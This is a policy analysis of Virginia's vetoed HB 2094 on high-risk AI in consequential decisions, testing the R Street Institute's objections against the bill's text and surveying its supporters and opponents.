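# R Street Institute's opposition to Virginia's HB 2094 on high-risk AI

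## What HB 2094 would have required

HB 2094 was a Virginia bill on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's housing, work, credit and similar matters. The legislature passed it narrowly in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill history, *HB2094* (2025). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C., testified against the bill and welcomed the veto.

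### R Street and Adam Thierer

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street in 2012. R Street's *About R Street* says its mission is to support free markets and "limited, effective government." Its policy is to accept no government funding, though it took a potentially forgivable federal pandemic loan in 2020. It disclosed the loan in its *RSI PPP Statement May 2020*, which lists its funders as foundations, corporations and individuals. Its revenue in 2024 was $15.1 million, 99.2% of it from contributions, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *R Street Institute*. Those figures combine all contributions, so they don't show how much came from technology companies. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* records a two-year general-support grant of $1.25 million in March 2024.

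The R Street Institute routinely fights state bills. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes state staff who testify before committees and build coalitions "to advance and defeat bills." Its main critic of HB 2094 was Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow on its technology and innovation team. He joined in 2022 after 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to his R Street staff page, *Adam Thierer*. His books include *Permissionless Innovation* (2016).

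### Where the bill came from

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat, filed the bill on January 7, 2025. She modeled it on Colorado's SB 24-205, the first state law of its kind, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 and Colorado has since repealed. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reports that the Colorado law was itself based on a Connecticut bill by Senator James Maroney that failed in 2024.

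Maroney also chaired the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. The R Street Institute's analysis of the veto presents the group as the source of "copycat bills" in about a dozen states, which in its view mixed the European Union's AI Act with the Biden administration's approach. Pluribus News gives a more neutral account, in which more than 60 lawmakers began meeting in September 2023 and the group later passed 200 members from at least 45 states. It grew out of earlier work on privacy laws, when the technology industry told legislators that it disliked a patchwork of state rules. Common definitions were supposed to help make those rules more consistent.

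R Street is right that a template existed. Maldonado and other members of a multistate group of lawmakers announced plans to release draft model legislation by early January 2025 in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. The Consumer Federation of America gave them feedback on one such framework, as described in *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*. In *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems*, MultiState counted 17 bills of this type in 10 states. But the letter's signers also wrote that a model bill from one member did not imply endorsement by the others. The steering committee also included Republicans, among them Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, whose rewritten bill R Street praises in the same article that criticizes the group.

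The charge of importing European-style regulation is harder to settle. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that convened the group and gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector, later denied doing so, though it had its own reputation to protect. It withdrew from the group on February 25, 2025, five days after HB 2094 cleared the legislature.

### Which decisions and which systems

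Nearly everything in the final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), hangs on two definitions. A "consequential decision" is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets any of the following:

- parole, probation, a pardon or other release from incarceration or court supervision
- education enrollment or an education opportunity
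- access to employment
- a financial or lending service
- access to health care services
- housing
- insurance
- marital status
- a legal service

Parts of this list would have had little effect. The bill's definition of a "person" excludes governments, so a parole board could not have been a deployer (a business that uses a high-risk system to make a consequential decision), and private firms rarely decide who gets parole or who is married. The employment entry is unclear because a "consumer" is a Virginia resident acting only in an individual or household context, and the definition excludes anyone acting in an employment context. Job applicants presumably count, since otherwise the entry would cover almost nothing, but a defense lawyer could have argued that they don't.

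HB 2094 defined a "high-risk" AI system as one specifically intended to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in making one. To be a substantial factor, an AI output has to be capable of altering the decision and has to serve as its "principal basis." That second condition limits the bill's reach, because an output is the principal basis only when a business uses it without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, or without "meaningful consideration by a human." The wording leaves unclear whether both kinds of human attention must be missing or only one. If both must be missing, having a clerk glance at each result is enough to take the system out of the bill, but if the absence of either is enough, a glance does not help. A closing section tells courts to construe consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly, which favors the second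 reading, though no court ever had to decide the question.

The definition excludes four kinds of task: narrow procedural tasks, improving the result of a finished human activity, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment that bears on a consequential decision. The bill also excludes 19 technologies by name. Six are security tools (anti-fraud technology without facial recognition, anti-malware, anti-virus, cybersecurity, firewalls, and spam and robocall filtering). Five are internet infrastructure (domain registration, website loading, networking, web caching, and web hosting), and five are everyday software (calculators, databases, data storage, spell-checking, and spreadsheets). The other three are AI-enabled video games, autonomous vehicles, and chatbots that give information or recommendations under a policy forbidding discriminatory or unlawful content.

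### What companies would have had to do

The bill's duties all concern algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and is based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "unlawful" seems to tie the bill to discrimination that other law already forbids. Both deployers and developers (businesses that build or substantially modify a high-risk system and make it available to others) would have had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

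The bill's duty of care would have required developers mostly to document their systems for customers. Before supplying a system, a developer would have had to give the customer a statement of its intended uses and documentation of its limitations, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, how the developer had tested it, what outputs to expect, and how a person should use and monitor it. The customer had to be able to complete its own impact assessment from these materials. A developer that substantially modified the system had 90 days to update the disclosures. Developers of high-risk generative systems also had to make synthetic content identifiable, with exceptions for text and some other material. Companies could withhold trade secrets, but they had to disclose that they were withholding information and explain why.

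HB 2094 would have required deployers to have a risk management policy and program and an impact assessment before using a high-risk AI system for a consequential decision. The policy and program had to name the processes and people responsible for finding and reducing discrimination. The impact assessment, written by the deployer, had to cover the system's purpose, data and outputs, discrimination risks, performance and reliability, and safeguards after launch. The deployer had to assess the system again before relying on a significant update, a term the final text leaves undefined. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment done for another law counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. *Victory in Virginia*, an article from the bill's supporters, singles out this last clause as a way to avoid redundant paperwork. Deployers had to keep the records,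 including raw evaluation data, for at least three years after the system's last use. They did not have to submit either document for state approval, but the attorney general could demand both in an investigation.

Under HB 2094, by the time a high-risk system interacted with a consumer, the deployer would have had to disclose that the system was AI, what it was for, what decision was at stake, and, in plain language, which personal characteristics it measured and why they mattered. The decision would then have had to follow without undue delay. If it went against the consumer and relied on personal data beyond what the consumer had supplied, the deployer would have had to explain the principal reasons, including the AI's part in them and the sources of the data. The deployer would also have had to offer a chance to correct errors and an appeal, with human review where technically reasonable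 and practicable.

In return, the bill would have given companies two legal protections. In a suit by the attorney general, a court would have presumed that a business had used reasonable care if it had complied with the section of the bill that applied to it, unless the state proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). A system would also have been presumed to meet the bill's related requirements if it conformed to the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework.

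### Exemptions and enforcement

Banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders and their affiliates and service providers would have been treated as complying with the bill if a state or federal regulator had jurisdiction over them under published guidance or rules on high-risk AI. Insurers would have been exempt if the State Corporation Commission or a comparable federal body supervised them and could examine them under rules on unfair discrimination, or under AI guidance that helps prevent it. The health care exemption covered telehealth providers and entities under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, when AI made recommendations that a provider had to act on, or did administrative, quality, security or internal cost work. Many of the largest users of AI in lending, insurance and health care, three of the bill's nine kinds of decision, could therefore have avoided its requirements.

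Other exemptions were looser. The bill would not have restricted a company's ability to provide a service that a consumer specifically requested, or to take steps at a consumer's request before entering into a contract. Read broadly, this could exempt many decisions, since most people who face a lending or rental decision have asked for one. The Consumer Federation of America had warned the multistate group about overbroad exemptions in bills like this one. HB 2094 did put the burden of proving an exemption on the company claiming it.

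Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. It gave injured people no private right of action, though it also left their existing claims under other law alone. The penalties were:

- up to $1,000 for a violation
- $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful violation
- in both cases, reasonable attorney fees, expenses and costs on top

Each violation would have counted separately. If a court had treated every unexplained rejection as its own violation, the penalties for 50 rejections could have been as much as $50,000, or $500,000 if the violations were willful.

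Before suing, the attorney general would have had to consult the company and determine whether it could cure the violation. If it could, the attorney general could have allowed 45 days to do so, but would not have had to. The decision would have depended on factors such as the company's size, the number of violations and the likelihood of injury to the public. A company that found its own violation would have had a firmer defense if it fixed the problem within 45 days, notified the attorney general with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the law. According to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), the attorney general's office expected to need three more staff at $425,475 a year. The law would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

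### A landlord with a scoring tool

Suppose a Virginia landlord buys software that scores rental applicants from credit and eviction records and automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff. Housing is on the bill's list of covered decisions, and an applicant who lives in Virginia and wants a home is a consumer. Someone moving from Maryland is not yet a resident, so the bill apparently would not protect them. The software is high-risk because it makes the decision by itself, and the exception for preparatory tasks doesn't apply because no later assessment follows. The vendor is the developer and must provide the documentation.

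The landlord is the deployer. Before using the tool, it would have needed the risk program and the impact assessment. It would also have had to post a public summary of how it manages discrimination risk and tell applicants about the tool and what it measures. It would have had to give each rejected applicant the reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal, but only because the tool uses records from outside the application form. The landlord might have claimed an exemption by arguing that screening is a step the applicant requested before signing a lease, but it would have had to prove this to a court instructed to read exemptions narrowly.

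Suppose the same landlord instead had an employee open every file, read the score alongside references and pay records, and sometimes overrule it. Because a person would be meaningfully considering each output, the score would no longer be the principal basis of the decision, and so would not be a substantial factor in it. The system would then probably not be high-risk, and none of the bill's duties would apply, including the duty to notify the applicant. She might lose the apartment over the same bad eviction record and never learn that software had scored her.

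"Probably" is needed because the test concerns what the system is *intended* to do. If the vendor sells the product as an automatic decision-maker, one careful customer may not change its status. If the employee approves 300 scores in an afternoon, it is again unclear whether the scores are the "principal basis" for the decisions.

### How it differed from Colorado's law and from its own first draft

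That landlord's system could have fallen under Colorado's SB 24-205, which counted an AI output as a substantial factor if it assisted in making a decision and could alter the outcome, even if an employee read and weighed the score. This is the biggest difference between the two measures, and it is consistent with what two law firms wrote before the veto. Williams Mullen's *Virginia’s High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor’s Signature* (2025) called Virginia's scope narrower, and Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) found its language more industry-friendly. Colorado's law also protected any resident, while Virginia's bill excluded people acting in a commercial or employment context. Colorado required companies to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general, which Virginia did not. HB 2094 was stricter in one respect,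 because it lacked Colorado's exemption from the risk program and the impact assessment for many deployers with fewer than 50 employees.

Maldonado's bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature. The table compares the version the Virginia General Assembly printed in January with the enrolled version.

| | Introduced, January 7 | Enrolled, March 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Eight kinds, including cost and terms | Nine kinds (marital status added), but only provision or denial |
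| Excluded technologies | 18 | 19 (autonomous vehicles added) |
| Who has duties | Developers, deployers, integrators, distributors | Developers and deployers |
| Developer's duty of care | None | Yes, for intended and contracted uses |
| Reasons, correction, appeal | Every adverse decision | Only adverse decisions using data from beyond the consumer |
| Exemption for banks | Only if their regulator's AI rules were as strict and required audits | If published AI guidance or rules applied to them |
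| Risk program | At least as strict as a recognized framework, and reasonable for the firm's size and costs | Reasonable in light of recognized frameworks, with no mention of size |
| Fines | Up to $1,000; $1,000 to $10,000 if willful | The same |

The first draft covered a tool that set a higher deposit for some tenants. Because the last draft dropped "cost and terms," it covered such a tool only if the deposit amounted to a refusal. Most of the other changes also favored business, but the new duty of care for developers did not, nor did the loss of any allowance for a small firm's size in judging its risk program.

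A House committee substitute of January 27 would have given deployers the presumption of reasonable care only after an outside auditor from the attorney general's list had checked the system for bias. It would also have required them to publish the system's logic and the results of their latest impact assessment online. The House rejected that version on February 3 in favor of another committee's. The Senate substitute of February 12 no longer included the audit condition or the separate duties for integrators.

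## R Street's arguments against the bill, tested against its text

R Street put its case against HB 2094 in writing twice before the veto. Thierer (2025) addressed a House subcommittee on January 27 in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*. He and Robert Melvin, R Street's state government affairs director for the Northeast, then asked Youngkin for a veto in a letter on February 20, the day the bill cleared the legislature (R Street Institute, 2025).

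The bill changed considerably between those dates. In his testimony, Thierer objects to rules for "distributors," which appear in the draft Maldonado filed on January 7, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025). The General Assembly's substitute of the same title, dated the same day as the testimony, does not mention distributors. It is unclear which text the subcommittee had, but Thierer had evidently prepared for the January 7 draft, so in fairness his testimony should be judged against that draft, and the letter against the final text.

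### The European model

Thierer told the subcommittee that HB 2094 was "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy." He meant mainly the AI Act, the European Union law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. He argued that such rules had wrecked Europe's technology industry and would do the same to Virginia's.

HB 2094 does resemble the EU's AI Act. In *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What’s Next for State-Level AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli found that the bill has the same four exclusions from "high-risk" as the AI Act and all the core elements of its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The rule on labeling synthetic content is so close to the European one, including its special treatment of artistic work, that she concluded the drafters had copied it. She also traced the idea of a decision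 with a legal or "similarly significant" effect to the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The shared definition of AI is weaker evidence of copying from the EU, because both texts took it from the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development, an international body that approved it in 2019, during the first Trump administration.

Caroli thought the differences mattered far more. The main ones in her comparison are these:

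| | HB 2094 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 6,000 words | Almost 90,000 words |
| What it regulates | Companies | Companies and the AI systems themselves |
| High-risk uses | Nine kinds of decision | More than 40 uses in eight areas, plus 20 types of regulated product |
| Duties of the maker | Two | Ten, plus nine requirements for each system |
| Duties of the user | Three | Four |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | National authorities that can inspect without notice and pull a system from the market |
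| Fines for breaking the high-risk rules | Up to $10,000, if willful | Up to €15 million |

The gap in the last row looks slightly wider than it was, because Virginia would have counted each violation separately. But a company would have needed about 1,500 willful violations to owe $15 million, and the AI Act's limit can exceed that for large companies, at 3% of worldwide turnover.

Most of what Virginia borrowed from Europe would also have helped business. The four exclusions exempt systems from the bill. The presumption of compliance for companies that follow a recognized standard covers much more in Virginia than in Europe, where, according to Caroli, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard covers at most part of a single obligation. Of the borrowed rules, only the labeling rule clearly adds work. In *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, the law firm Greenberg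 Traurig also found the AI Act stricter.

Caroli thinks Virginia could have reached further than Europe on one point. HB 2094 leaves out a sentence in the international definition about AI systems' varying autonomy, and she worries that it would therefore have covered simple, decades-old software that the AI Act might exempt. I think she overstates this, since the bill covers only systems based on machine learning, which excludes programs that follow hand-written rules. But a basic credit score derived from past data could well have counted.

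R Street's comparison with the AI Act fits the January draft better than the final bill. The draft required distributors to withdraw, disable or recall a system they had reason to think was breaking the rules, and the AI Act also gives distributors duties. The bill no longer included this requirement when Thierer and Melvin wrote to the governor.

The claim about Europe's decline is harder to assess. Thierer points out that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and only two are European, but these figures don't show what caused the gap. The AI Act was new when he testified, and the GDPR dates from 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants. Even if European rules did do the damage, they were much heavier than Virginia's.

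The letter contrasts this European model with the Trump administration's AI policy and also raises free speech concerns. The bill's final text is fairly protective of speech. It removes any obligation that would adversely affect a person's First Amendment rights and exempts purely written content from labeling.

### Vague terms and permits

Thierer called terms such as "consequential decisions" and "substantial factors" remarkably ambiguous. He predicted that companies would have to wait while officials interpreted them "as part of a highly politicized permitting process."

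R Street was right that the bill is ambiguous. The final text appears to have a drafting error in a central definition. It says a substantial factor is one that "uses the principal basis" for a decision, where the January draft says that the factor *is* the principal basis. A small company unsure whether the law covered it would have needed a lawyer to find out.

ALEC Action (2025), a conservative advocacy group, took the argument further, warning that the definitions could cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning or algorithms. They could not, because the bill covered only nine kinds of decision and excluded many common technologies by name. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had the opposite worry, that companies could decide for themselves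 that the bill didn't apply to them. Loose wording would probably have frightened cautious firms and given bolder ones an excuse not to comply.

No version of the bill includes a permitting process. The January 7 draft, the January 27 substitute and the final bill all let a deployer write its own impact assessment and start using the system without anyone's approval. None of them creates a new agency. All three mention "associated regulations," but none assigns any office to write them.

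The outside audit in the January 27 substitute was the closest thing to a permit. A company without an audit would have had a weaker defense in court but could still have used its product.

Thierer also objected to language about "only releasing products that are 'in the public interest.'" His sentence covers the AI Act as well as HB 2094, so he may have had the European text in mind. In all three Virginia versions, the phrase appears in the exemptions, where it eases the bill's restrictions rather than adding the one he feared. For example, companies could still carry out approved research or take public health measures that were in the public interest.

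The letter to Youngkin omits the earlier reference to permits. After the veto, however, the R Street Institute wrote of bills like this one that state bureaucrats "must determine which AI innovations are allowed to go to market." That claim was wrong about HB 2094 in both January and March.

The objection that survives is to ex ante regulation, meaning rules that impose duties before anyone has shown any harm. HB 2094 was that kind of bill, since a deployer would have had to finish its paperwork before using the system. R Street goes too far in calling this "guilty until proven innocent." The attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, and a company that had followed the required steps would have had a presumption in its favor. A company would have carried the burden of proof when it claimed an exemption or argued in its defense that it had found and fixed a violation itself.

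Landlords and lenders already used automated scores, so the harms were also less hypothetical than R Street suggests when the letter refers to technologies that "have not yet even been developed or widely deployed." Caroli's criticism that the bill might cover decades-old technology is hard to reconcile with R Street's argument.

### Existing law

R Street's most important argument, and its best, is that existing law already prohibits algorithmic discrimination. It matters most because there is little reason to demand paperwork beforehand if harm from AI is easy to find and punish afterward. Thierer told the subcommittee that any algorithmic discrimination is "already flatly illegal" because Virginia bans discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations, and its consumer protection code forbids unfair and deceptive practices.

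The bill's wording supports him, since the word "unlawful" in its definition apparently limits it to discrimination that other law already forbids. The bill added procedures for preventing discrimination and for telling people about decisions made by software.

A good reply is that people can't use their rights if they don't know that an algorithm rejected them. HB 2094 gives "ensuring consumers receive information about consequential decisions affecting them" as one of its two purposes. If a landlord automatically rejects applicants below a certain score, an applicant who gets a bare refusal has no reason to suspect that software rejected her, let alone that it treats people like her worse than others. Under HB 2094 she would have learned that a system had scored her, what it measured and where the data came from, which might be enough to take to a lawyer.

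It also might not be enough. To show that a cutoff harms one group more than another, she would need to know how other applicants fared, and the notice would not have included that. The landlord's impact assessment might have helped, but the bill gave her no right to see it. If the attorney general obtained a copy, it would have been exempt from Virginia's freedom of information law. And if an employee gave each score meaningful consideration, the landlord would probably not have owed her a notice at all.

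Neither the testimony nor the letter discusses the duty to notify consumers, though R Street's own principle leaves room for one. The letter recommends relying on existing laws and then supplementing them "in a targeted fashion if gaps are identified." Consumers' not knowing that software made a decision about them looks like such a gap. A short bill requiring only notice and reasons would have filled most of it without risk programs or impact assessments.

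The federal half of the argument has also weakened since Thierer and Melvin made it in February. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody intended to discriminate. This rule matters a great deal for algorithms, which have no intentions and can produce unequal results from neutral-looking data. The order didn't repeal any statute, and people can still bring their own suits under the laws that allow them. But private suits depend on people knowing what happened to them, so the order strengthens the reply to R Street.

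### Compliance costs

R Street argued that only the largest technology companies could afford to comply. The argument has some merit, because writing a policy and an assessment costs a firm with ten employees nearly as much as a firm with a thousand, which is a heavier burden for the smaller firm. But the figures quoted in the debate are weak evidence of how heavy the burden would have been.

Thierer cited the state's estimate of $425,475 a year for new staff and predicted that Virginia would need far more of them. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget describes these as two assistant attorneys general and a paralegal or investigator, so the figure covers only the state's own enforcement spending, not businesses' compliance costs. Thierer complained that no state agency had studied the effect on businesses, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made the same complaint to Youngkin.

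In the Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *VIPP Press Release HB2094 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy director Caleb Taylor said that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, and large corporations more than $10 million. The small-business range is too wide to be much use to a shop owner, since the top is fifty times the bottom.

The most widely quoted estimate came from the Chamber of Progress, a coalition with the backing of dozens of technology companies. It exists in two sizes:

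- $290 million for Virginia's "AI stakeholders," according to the group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, in Cardinal News. CIO Dive gives the same amount for "AI innovators" and dates the analysis to February 2025.
- Nearly $30 million for AI developers, according to R Street's article on the veto. The National Law Review also has this amount, which it credits to industry analysts.

A misplaced decimal point could explain the difference, as $29 million is a tenth of $290 million. Or the smaller figure might cover only developers, while the larger one includes deployers too. Neither Kovacevich nor R Street says how the Chamber of Progress made its estimate, which companies it counted, or how many years the estimate covers. Kovacevich adds only that each model update would bring further costs.

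His article allows a rough check. He values Virginia's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so $290 million would be about 17% of it, and $29 million less than 2%. The comparison is loose because many deployers are landlords, lenders and employers outside that sector. Still, 17% seems high for a bill whose requirements a company could often avoid by having a person properly consider each result. EPIC wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the loopholes were so large that the bill would have been "almost meaningless in practice." If EPIC was even partly right, many companies would have paid little. Neither version of the estimate deserves much weight until someone shows the method behind it.

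The bill's text supports R Street's case better than the figures do, because the final version did not exempt small firms or expressly make allowances for them in judging their risk programs.

R Street's testimony and later article focus mostly on AI entrepreneurs and startups, which are the wrong small firms to worry about. Caroli points out that HB 2094 puts more of the burden on deployers, which are often small and know little about the technology. Her example is a public school trying to implement the fifty pages of ISO/IEC 42001. It's a poor example, because the bill doesn't apply to government bodies and requires only a program that is reasonable in light of such standards. A private school or a landlord with twenty apartments would be a better one.

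Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that backed the bill, partly conceded the point. According to Andrews, he thought the bill might shift too many obligations from developers to deployers, though he considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice.

Thierer's last point about cost was that HB 2094 would add to a patchwork of state laws. He was right, but the bill would probably have let a company reuse a similar assessment it had already written for Colorado.

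### Lawsuits

The letter to Youngkin adds an argument that Thierer did not make in January. It warns that HB 2094 fails "to clearly limit the potential for frivolous litigation" and that the resulting liability would crush small businesses and startups.

On its face, this is wrong. Only the attorney general could have enforced HB 2094, so a rejected tenant could not have sued under it, whether her case was frivolous or not.

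A narrower version of the worry is more plausible. The bill left existing claims alone, but it also created a new duty to use reasonable care against discrimination. If the tenant sued the landlord for negligence under ordinary Virginia law, her lawyer could cite HB 2094 as evidence of what a careful landlord does and argue that this one fell short. Courts sometimes accept this argument, and in some cases treat violating a statute as negligence in itself. The landlord could not rely on the bill's presumption of reasonable care in response, because it applied only in suits by the attorney general.

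He would have had other answers. A court might well refuse to let a plaintiff use negligence law to get around an express ban on private suits. The final text also says that compliance with it shall not be read to "modify or otherwise affect" existing causes of action, which suggests that the legislature didn't want to change them. But that clause covers compliance with the bill, and the tenant would be alleging a failure to comply. A sentence barring use of the bill in other lawsuits would have settled the question, and R Street could reasonably have asked for one.

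HB 2094 could have led to more litigation in a simpler way, by producing evidence. Deployers would have had to give reasons for many rejections and keep their test data for years, and a plaintiff suing under civil rights law could have asked a court to order the data's release. But R Street can't easily object to this. If existing law is the right remedy for algorithmic discrimination, some people will have to sue under it, and better evidence should help courts separate the good cases from the frivolous ones.

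The letter also notes that the EU had just abandoned its proposed AI liability directive. That directive concerned compensation claims by injured people, and HB 2094 did not create any such claims.

### What Thierer proposed instead

Thierer's testimony names two other Virginia bills he found more focused, though he wasn't enthusiastic about either. HB 2411 would have let the attorney general's consumer division set up programs against AI fraud and abuse. HB 2554 would have required a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" on content from generative AI.

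Both are narrower in subject than HB 2094, but they deal with fraud and fake images, which have little to do with whether a scoring tool treats loan applicants fairly. As Thierer describes it, HB 2554 might have gone further than HB 2094 on labeling, because HB 2094 required labels only from high-risk generative systems.

The broader law he preferred was Utah's, passed in 2024. It created a regulatory "sandbox" and an AI learning laboratory, where the state works with companies on new uses of AI and how to govern them. In a sandbox, a company typically tests a product under state supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. Virginia could have had a sandbox alongside HB 2094, because the bill exempted work done on AI systems in a government sandbox before their release. A sandbox gives officials more control over individual products than HB 2094 did, although companies can choose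 whether to enter one.

Thierer also praised Utah and other states for reviewing the powers they already have over AI. Of his suggestions, this one follows most directly from his argument about existing law. Virginia could have used such a review to check whether people denied an apartment or a loan by an algorithm have any way of learning that an algorithm was responsible.

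## Who supported and opposed the bill, and how it was vetoed

Thierer's testimony did not stop HB 2094. The House subcommittee that heard him on January 27 recommended the bill by 6 votes to 4, and the full committee approved it the same day. VPAP lists these votes on its way to the governor:

| Date | Who voted | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House communications subcommittee | 6–4 |
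| January 27 | House technology committee | 12–10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12–10 |
| February 4 | Full House | 51–47 |
| February 12 | Senate technology committee | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| February 14 | Senate finance committee | 9–4 |
| February 19 | Full Senate | 21–19 |
| February 20 | Full House, on the Senate's version | 52–46 |

News reports sometimes give the House vote as 51 to 47, but the House had to vote again after the Senate changed the bill.

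The floor votes split almost entirely along party lines. Democrats held the House by 51 to 49 and the Senate by 21 to 19, according to Schmidt's *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown* (2025). All the Democrats voted for the bill. The roll calls in FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) show one Republican joining them, Delegate N. Baxter Ennis, who voted no on February 4 and yes on February 20. The Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) describes the bill as having "bipartisan support," but Ennis was the only Republican who voted for it.

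### Business and free-market opponents

R Street was one of many opponents of the bill. On the day Thierer testified, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, wrote to the same subcommittee. It called Maldonado's goal laudable but asked for more time to check the bill against existing Virginia law. On February 19, before the House took its final vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent a second letter asking Youngkin to veto the bill. R Street made the same request the next day.

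The Chamber's best point was that HB 2094 gave small businesses no explicit relief, unlike Virginia's consumer privacy law. The letter also cites the Chamber's own finding that 98% of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled. That figure is a poor guide to how many firms the bill would have covered, since few such tools are used to decide who gets a loan or an apartment.

The Chamber also complained that the General Assembly had never analyzed whether current law, such as the Virginia Human Rights Act, already dealt with the harms in question. Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025) reports that the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science backed the legislation, and Maldonado said she had worked on it for over a year. The commission's backing did not amount to the law-by-law review the Chamber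 wanted. The Chamber argued that lawmakers should look for gaps in existing law and regulate only where they found some, which leaves room for a later bill.

The Chamber of Progress, which calls itself center-left, also opposed the bill, so the opposition did not come only from the right. Kovacevich, its chief executive, has worked for Google and for Democrats in Congress. In Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), he warned that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town." He wanted the state to strengthen its civil rights laws instead, but summed this up as "just enforce the laws already on the books," which is a different proposal. Of the two, R Street proposed only enforcing existing laws. Kovacevich also predicted that the courts would probably dismantle the law, but didn't say on what grounds.

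Three other groups made similar arguments:

- NetChoice, a technology trade association, told Youngkin that the bill followed a restrictive European model, which was R Street's argument too.
- ALEC Action urged him on February 28 to rely on existing consumer protection and discrimination law. It offered a model bill based on Utah's AI law and praised his own record on AI at length.
- The Virginia Institute for Public Policy warned of competition from China and of damage to the state's data centers, which it credited with 74,000 jobs, as Barnabi, in *Virginia bill could raise costs for businesses in pursuit of AI guidelines*, reported.

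The data center warning is the weakest of these. HB 2094 explicitly excluded data storage and web hosting, and it imposed duties on developers and deployers regardless of where the servers were. A data center in Loudoun County could have kept running a scoring tool for an Ohio bank without the bill applying to the data center or the bank.

### Consumer groups that wanted a stronger bill

EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America also opposed HB 2094, because they thought it would protect almost nobody. Their joint letter to the Senate of February 16, EPIC (2025), is headed "oppose unless amended" and asks for eight changes:

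- prohibit the development and use of AI tools that discriminate
- remove the rebuttable presumptions that protect companies
- close the loopholes in "high-risk AI system" and "substantial factor"
- protect people acting in a commercial or employment context
- stop companies from refusing an appeal because they think it isn't in the consumer's "best interest"
- narrow the exemptions that release entire organizations
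- limit companies' power to withhold information, even from the attorney general, as confidential or a security risk
- let injured consumers sue

The Senate made none of these changes. Three days later it passed the text that its technology committee had approved on February 12.

Nearly every item on the consumer groups' list would have made the bill worse from R Street's point of view. The groups wanted consumers to have the right to sue, while R Street feared frivolous lawsuits. They also wanted to remove the liability protection already in the bill, although the U.S. Chamber had asked in January for more protection for small businesses acting in good faith. Maldonado could not have made changes to satisfy one side without losing more support from the other.

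EPIC said it was "pleased" with the veto but noted that industry had opposed the bill for very different reasons. EPIC wanted to work with Virginia lawmakers on a stronger bill the next year. Consumer Reports policy analyst Grace Gedye said in Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) that she appreciated the bill's intent, but that many companies could have evaded it and legislators "should be setting their sights higher."

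The history of privacy law helps explain why consumer advocates might prefer no law to a weak one. Virginia passed an industry-approved privacy framework in 2021. Consumer advocates complained that it favored business, but most of the 19 states with such laws have since drawn on it, according to Pluribus News. A weak AI law could have spread the same way, and EPIC seems to have had this in mind when it told other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes. The drawback of this strategy is that the veto left Virginians without even the notices and explanations that HB 2094 would have required.

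### The bill's supporters

Maldonado presented the bill as a compromise. On February 12 she told the Senate technology committee that every group that had approached committee members had gotten some of what it wanted but not all. Some businesses supported the bill. According to Andrews, representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the committee that they supported the amended version, though neither was an AI startup of the kind R Street worried about. Andrews names no labor union or civil rights organization among the supporters.

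The Transparency Coalition, whose co-founder Jai Jaisimha testified for Maldonado's bills, argued that clear rules would help the technology industry as well as the public. In *Victory in Virginia*, Jaisimha says they would give the state's tech sector the "assurance and clarity" it needed to grow.

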